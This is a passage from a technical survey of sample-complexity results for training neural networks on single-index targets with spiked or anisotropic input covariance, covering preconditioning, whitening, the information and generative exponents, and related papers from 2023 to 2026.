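The balance changes if the neuron is trained with the squared loss but is not constrained to the sphere. Braun and colleagues start their neuron with an input whose standard deviation ρ is of constant order. At that scale the push, ρm/2, exceeds the pull for any k above 2 while m is small. If ρ started small enough, the pull would exceed the push, because the pull on a ReLU neuron does not depend on the length of w. In the example with d = 10,000, θ = 100 and k = 4, this would require ρ to start below about 0.02, whereas on the sphere it is 0.1. These calculations describe only the exact gradient at the start of training, and neither paper proves a theorem about the squared loss without the sphere constraint.

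*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* cites the 2023 failure as a case where spherical training is a poor guide to ordinary training. The comparison above suggests that the choice of loss and the size of the initial output explain more of the difference than the spherical constraint does.

On isotropic data, the choice between the squared loss and the correlation loss hardly matters. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) points out that for a neuron on the sphere, rotational symmetry gives both losses the same gradient in the infinite-data limit. A spike in the data breaks this symmetry. The correlation loss also keeps falling as predictions with the right sign grow larger, so it can find a direction, but a separate step must then fit the size and shape of the function. Most regression uses the squared loss, so "ordinary" describes Braun and colleagues'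 update rule better than their whole procedure.

### Which bound is weaker

The formulas imply that Braun and colleagues' 2025 bound is stronger than the 2023 bound, which they give as d·m₀^(−2(k−1)), although they also remark that theirs is in general weaker. On isotropic data, where m₀ is about d^(−1/2) and tr(Σ) = d, the 2025 bound is d^(k−1) and the 2023 bound is d^k. For k of 3 or more and any covariance that their theorem covers, the 2025 bound is smaller by a factor of (d/tr(Σ))·m₀^(−2), which is never below one, ignoring logarithmic and other slowly growing factors.

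The gap on isotropic data is the one that already existed between the older proofs for online and full-batch training. It is therefore not an advantage of the 2023 bound, and the remark is wrong to attribute it to gradient flow, which needs no choice of step size.

### Preconditioning and newer optimisers

Some effects of the covariance remain after the push is removed. In *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025) studied a single full-batch step on the squared loss from a small initial output, with k = 1 and a random target direction u. Every neuron moves along the average of label times input, as on isotropic data. But with ample data this average points along Σu, which for a general u differs in direction from u unless all variances are equal.

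When the spike μ is fully aligned with the target direction u, Σu is parallel to u, so the bias vanishes. When the spike's direction is random relative to the target, Σu = u + θ⟨μ, u⟩μ, and the second term has length about θ/√d. With d = 10,000 and θ = 1,000, it is ten times as long as the first, so the neurons turn mostly towards the spike.

Zhang and colleagues correct this by preconditioning the gradient, multiplying it by the inverse of the estimated input covariance. This is a simplified form of KFAC, an optimiser that rescales each layer's gradient using estimated covariance matrices. The step then moves the neurons along the ridge regression estimate of the target direction. This estimate's overlap with u tends to one as n/d grows and the ridge penalty shrinks. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues had already used the same inverse covariance to reduce the number of samples needed.

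In simulations with d = 200 and n = 6,000, Zhang and colleagues gave half of the coordinates variance 1 + ε and the other half 1 − ε. The preconditioned step stayed accurate as ε grew, while the plain step deteriorated. For the link and noise level they used, their formula gives the plain step an overlap of about 0.95 at ε = 0 and 0.69 as ε approaches one, so under moderate anisotropy the plain step is less accurate but still partly recovers the direction.

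They tested batch normalisation on a different problem, in which 15 outputs depend linearly on the same eight-dimensional projection of the input. It let the training loss converge, but the network did not recover the projection. Batch normalisation in effect equalises the input variances, so the network learns the projection in rescaled coordinates that no longer fit when the covariance changes. This raises a concern about transfer to new data, but it does not directly count against the 2023 remedy, which divides each neuron's input by a single number and leaves the input coordinates unchanged.

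Muon, a recent optimiser for large networks, adjusts the gradient without estimating the input covariance. It keeps the singular vectors of a layer's gradient matrix and makes the singular values equal. A direction with large input variance can therefore no longer dominate the update merely because its singular value is large. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) concludes that in phase retrieval, where k = 2, this kind of update reduces the misalignment that unequal variances cause. Much of the theory of such methods concerns a single update, but *Phases of Muon* (2026) derives their explicit dynamics on anisotropic data throughout training.

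Even when training finds the direction, unequal input variances can slow its later stages. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analysed phase retrieval with input variances that decline as a power law. Two numbers describe the state of training on isotropic data, but these inputs required an infinite system of coupled equations. The neuron quickly escapes its low initial overlap with the target, then converges slowly, learning the target's components along low-variance directions last. How fast the variances decline determines how the error falls over time.

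## 2023 to 2026: how spike size and alignment set the number of samples

Once training normalises the neuron's input, the number of examples needed depends mainly on m₀, the neuron's initial overlap with the target direction. A spike can raise m₀ even if it only partly matches the target direction. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues calculated this increase for a spike of size θ ≈ d^β whose overlap ⟨u, μ⟩ with the target direction is of order d^(−r), where r = 0 means full alignment and r = 1/2 means the overlap expected by chance.

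Two shortcuts that work when u = μ fail under partial alignment. Wu points out that principal component analysis finds μ instead of u, and that a single plain gradient step turns the neurons towards Σu. That step can give the neurons a better start, but they still need further training.

### Two bounds

For normalised gradient flow on a general covariance Σ, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the neuron finds the target direction if n exceeds about

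d · cond(Σ)² · m₀^(−2(k−1)),

where cond(Σ) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest input variance, or 1 + θ for a single spike. This count is for a fixed accuracy and leaves out logarithmic factors. Reaching an overlap of 1 − ε also takes about d · cond(Σ)²/ε² examples.

The proof again compares signal with noise. At the start, m grows at a rate of at least m₀^(k−1) times the smallest variance, up to constants. The sampling error is at most about √(d/n) times the largest variance. Requiring the growth rate to exceed the sampling error gives the formula.

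Preconditioning removes both variances from the comparison. The count falls to about

d · m₀^(−2(k−1)).

On isotropic data, m₀ is about d^(−1/2) and both formulas give the familiar d^k.

The factor cond(Σ)² probably overstates the number of examples needed when the spike is aligned. If u = μ, the initial growth rate contains the largest variance rather than the smallest, so the neuron should be able to leave its starting region without the extra examples. The theorem covers every covariance and does not use this alignment.

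### Initial alignment in three regimes

For a spiked covariance, the initial alignment is

m₀ = (⟨w, u⟩ + θ⟨w, μ⟩⟨u, μ⟩) / √((1 + θ⟨w, μ⟩²)(1 + θ⟨u, μ⟩²)).

The overlap of a random w with both u and μ is about d^(−1/2). Since θ is at most of order d, the first factor under the root stays of constant order. The numerator is then about d^(−1/2)(1 + d^(β−r)), and the denominator is about √(1 + d^(β−2r)). Their ratio depends on how β compares with r and 2r.

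If β is below r, the neuron and the target correlate mainly through the direct overlap ⟨w, u⟩, and the spike does not affect m₀. If β is between r and 2r, they correlate mainly through the spike, and m₀ grows with both spike size and alignment. If β is above 2r, the spike also supplies most of the variance of ⟨u, x⟩, the target's argument. Turning u further towards μ then changes little, so the formula no longer includes r.

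| Regime | m₀ | Examples without preconditioning | Examples with preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β < r | d^(−1/2) | d^(k+2β) | d^k |
| r < β < 2r | d^(β−r−1/2) | d^(1+2β+(k−1)(1−2(β−r))) | d^(1+(k−1)(1−2(β−r))) |
| β > 2r | d^(−(1−β)/2) | d^(1+2β+(k−1)(1−β)) | d^(1+(k−1)(1−β)) |

As β approaches 1 with β above 2r, the number of samples approaches d³ without preconditioning and d with it, for any k. Without preconditioning, the bound improves on d^k only if k is at least 4 and β exceeds r(k−1)/(k−2). For k of 3 or less, the factor of cond(Σ)² cancels or outweighs the gain from the larger m₀.

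### An example with k = 4

On isotropic data, learning a link function with k = 4 by this method takes about d⁴ examples. The table below gives the counts for three spikes. The last column is for a neuron that starts in the spike direction instead of a random one.

| β | r | m₀ at a random start | Without preconditioning | With preconditioning | With preconditioning, starting at μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
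| 0.6 | 0 | d^(−0.2) | d^3.4 | d^2.2 | d |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | d^(−0.3) | d^4 | d^2.8 | d^1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | d^(−0.5) | d^4.6 | d^4 | d^3.1 |

With d = 1000 and constants ignored, the aligned spike reduces the number of samples from 1 trillion to about 16 billion, and preconditioning reduces it to about 4 million. For the spike with r = 0.4, the bound without preconditioning is no better than on isotropic data, because β equals the threshold 1.5r. When β = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the spike is uninformative and that bound is worse than on isotropic data. This does not prove that such a spike makes training harder, because the bound is only an upper bound.

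### Why preconditioning is different from whitening

Preconditioned flow follows the same equation as spherical gradient flow on whitened inputs, which are inputs multiplied by Σ^(−1/2) so that all variances are equal. The two differ in where the neuron starts, which is why the spike still helps even though preconditioning seems to undo it.

A weight vector w in the original coordinates becomes Σ^(1/2)w in the whitened ones. If w is uniformly random, this multiplication stretches its component along μ by √(1 + θ). The target becomes Σ^(1/2)u, which is also tilted towards μ, so the two vectors start closer together. For the aligned spike in the example, with d = 1000, the initial overlap is about 0.25 instead of 0.03. Whitening the data first and then drawing the weights uniformly tilts only the target, so the initial overlap is d^(−1/2) again and the number of samples returns to d⁴.

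Experiments in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) varied the exponent on the covariance matrix in the preconditioner. The exponent determined which directions the network favoured, and performance improved when these matched the directions that the target emphasised. The paper also cites a 2021 argument that whitening can harm generalisation because it removes information from the matrix of similarities between inputs.

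Starting at μ makes fuller use of the spike. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that one can estimate μ from unlabelled data. If the estimate is perfect, the preconditioned count is

d^(1+(k−1)·max(2r−β, 0)).

When β is above 2r, the neuron starts with an overlap of constant order and needs only about d examples. Even a spike aligned with the target only by chance helps (last row of the table), because the target direction is closer to μ in whitened coordinates.

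### Learning the link function

A further theorem covers the whole network. After training one neuron, the algorithm gives every neuron in the first layer the same direction. It then rescales the weights, adds random biases and fits the second layer, much as Ba and colleagues did. For ReLU neurons and a sufficiently smooth link, the same number of examples gives a test error of at most a constant times the noise variance, plus a term of order ε + 1/N, where N is the width. This constant need not be one, so the theorem does not guarantee that the error falls to the noise level.

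The theorems do not specify a step size for practical training, and the first layer in effect has only one neuron. The proof also requires a positive m₀ and the same sign condition as before, although Wu suggests that random biases might make the sign condition unnecessary.

The bounds are also not tight. For the aligned spike in the example, Braun and colleagues' bound for online descent is only d^1.2.

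### Lower bounds

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite a result by Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) that a rotationally invariant kernel needs at least d^(c(1−β)p) examples to learn a polynomial of degree p, where c is an unspecified constant. Feature learning therefore needs fewer examples than the kernel if p is large enough and k stays fixed. If c is one, as the eigenvalue calculation suggests for an aligned spike, the kernel needs d^(0.4p) examples at β = 0.6, which is more than the preconditioned network's d^2.2 when p is at least six.

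Lower bounds for gradient training usually concern correlational statistical queries, which return only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. The gradient of the squared loss has this form, apart from a term that does not involve the label. For isotropic data, these bounds suggest that a learner with a realistic amount of computing needs at least about d^(k/2) examples, if the noise in the averages is equated with the usual sampling error of n^(−1/2).

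Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues left the corresponding bound for structured inputs open. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proved one for general covariances, in terms of a quantity v that represents the typical initial alignment for a random target. But the theorem's conditions exclude a single spike with β above 1/2. For smaller spikes, v is about d^(−1/2), as on isotropic data, so the theorem does not show how a spike changes the number of examples. It is also informative only for targets whose alignment with the covariance is close to average. No lower bound here matches the three regimes.

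### Reusing examples

The information exponent k governs learners that use the label only through correlations. Transforming the labels first may make the problem much easier. For the link h₃, the average of yz is zero but the average of y³z is not, so cubing the labels reduces the exponent from 3 to 1.

In 2024, Damian and colleagues defined the generative exponent, k*, as the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label. They proved that statistical-query learners with a realistic amount of compute need at least about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that for polynomials, k* is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise. The gap between k and k* can therefore be arbitrarily large.

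Gradient descent can carry out such a transformation by using an example twice. Suppose a neuron starts at w = 0 and takes a step of size η on the correlation loss for one example (x, y). Its weights become ησ′(0)yx. The second step on the same example then adds η times

y · σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y) · x.

The example's own label now appears inside the nonlinear function σ′, which would not happen with a fresh example. Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d keeps the argument of σ′ at constant order.

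Dandi and colleagues used this effect in 2024 to show that, for some links with k above 2, two steps on a batch of about d examples reach a sizeable overlap. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu extended this to a full learning guarantee. Their network learns any polynomial single-index model from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and other links from about d^(k*−1) when k* is above 2. Arnaboldi and colleagues independently found a similar result for reaching a sizeable overlap. The proof by Lee and colleagues uses specially chosen polynomial activations, but they saw the same effect in a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons and the link h₃. Repeated steps on one batch reached a low test error with n roughly proportional to d, while online descent failed to find the direction even with more than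 d² examples.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) matches the lower bound on isotropic data for every k*. Its gradient-based algorithm, which uses perturbed weights, needs only about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger. The information exponent k still matters for other algorithms. For example, *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) reaches d^(k/2) by averaging the weights of a noisy training run and then applying online descent.

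None of these results covers a spiked covariance. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) note that the theory of both exponents assumes uncorrelated inputs. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* calls the effect of unequal variances on nonlinear feature learning "less well understood".

If Σ is known, we can whiten the inputs and apply the isotropic theorem, so about d examples are enough for any polynomial link, spike and alignment. The counts between d and d^k in the three regimes therefore describe a particular way of training. For polynomial links, a spike can reduce the number of examples the task itself requires only by bringing it below d.

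### Very wide networks trained with noise

Another way to avoid both exponents is to use a very wide network and add random noise to every gradient step. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) analysed this method for targets that depend on a fixed number of directions. Its theorem allows a general input covariance and does not require Gaussian data. The number of examples required does not depend on k or k*. It grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be far below d when the inputs have suitable structure.

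The method works because the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, although it is not convex in the weights of any one neuron. With enough neurons, some also start with an alignment to the target direction much larger than d^(−1/2). However, computing time can grow exponentially with the effective dimension, because learning the target accurately requires small noise, which makes the distribution of neurons converge very slowly.

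Wu gives an example in which the label is the sign of a product of k coordinates that are larger than the others by a factor of d^(α/2). About d^(1−α) samples are enough, but the width and training time are of order exp(d^(1−α)). Ignoring constants, d = 10,000 and α = 0.6 give about 40 samples and more than 10¹⁷ neurons. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu also give conditions under which training can take polynomial time if the weights stay on a curved surface such as a sphere.

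### Alignment in linear models

The effect of partial alignment is easier to follow in linear models. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied a two-layer linear network trained on spiked data. Starting from small weights, the network first learns the direction Σu, then turns towards the target u. In their simulation, θ is 20 and the spike has an overlap of 0.3 with the target. Σu then has an overlap of 0.99 with the spike but only 0.44 with the target, so most of the turn towards u happens in the second phase. With isotropic data, Σu and u are parallel, so there is no second phase. They also find that better alignment reduces the final error.

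Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They study linear regression with more dimensions d than examples n, using the smallest weight vector that fits all the training labels. They find that alignment reduces the error only if the spike size θ exceeds c(c − 2), where c = d/n. For c = 10, θ must exceed 80.

Much of the disagreement comes from the scale of the labels. Li and Sonthalia keep the length of the target vector fixed, so an aligned target produces labels with a larger variance. With c = 10, θ = 10 and no label noise, their formula gives an error of about 2.5 for a fully aligned target and 0.9 for a perpendicular one. But the label variances are 11 and 1, so the error is 22% of the variance in the aligned case and 90% in the perpendicular case. The 2023 papers hold the label variance fixed, and relative to that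 variance, alignment always helps in this linear model. Li and Sonthalia also report harm from alignment in nonlinear models, and when the labels weight the spike and the rest of the input differently. The change of scale may not explain those cases.

### Clustered features and image-like data

Cornacchia and Massoulié study non-Gaussian inputs. They divide the d features into a fixed number of clusters, each with a hidden variable equal to 1 or −1. Every feature is a noisy copy of its cluster's variable, and the label is any function of the hidden variables. A cluster could be, for example, a group of genes under common control.

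Their two-layer network needs only about log²d examples if the total signal strength grows in proportion to d. Its first layer is trained with a single gradient step, as in Ba and colleagues' method. In this setting, each cluster produces a variance spike of order d, so the result corresponds to β = 1 with full alignment, where the effective dimension no longer grows. The result extends the benefit of alignment to several hidden variables at once, but it requires very strong and redundant signals. The main theorem also uses a polynomial activation whose degree is at least 2 to the power of the number of clusters.

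*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) extends the analysis of the correlation loss from a single spike to image-like data with translation-invariant covariances, whose variances can follow a power law across frequencies. In this model, part of the information about the label is in the phases of the frequencies, which the covariance does not capture. The power law can still speed up learning by changing the strength of the phase signal relative to the noise.
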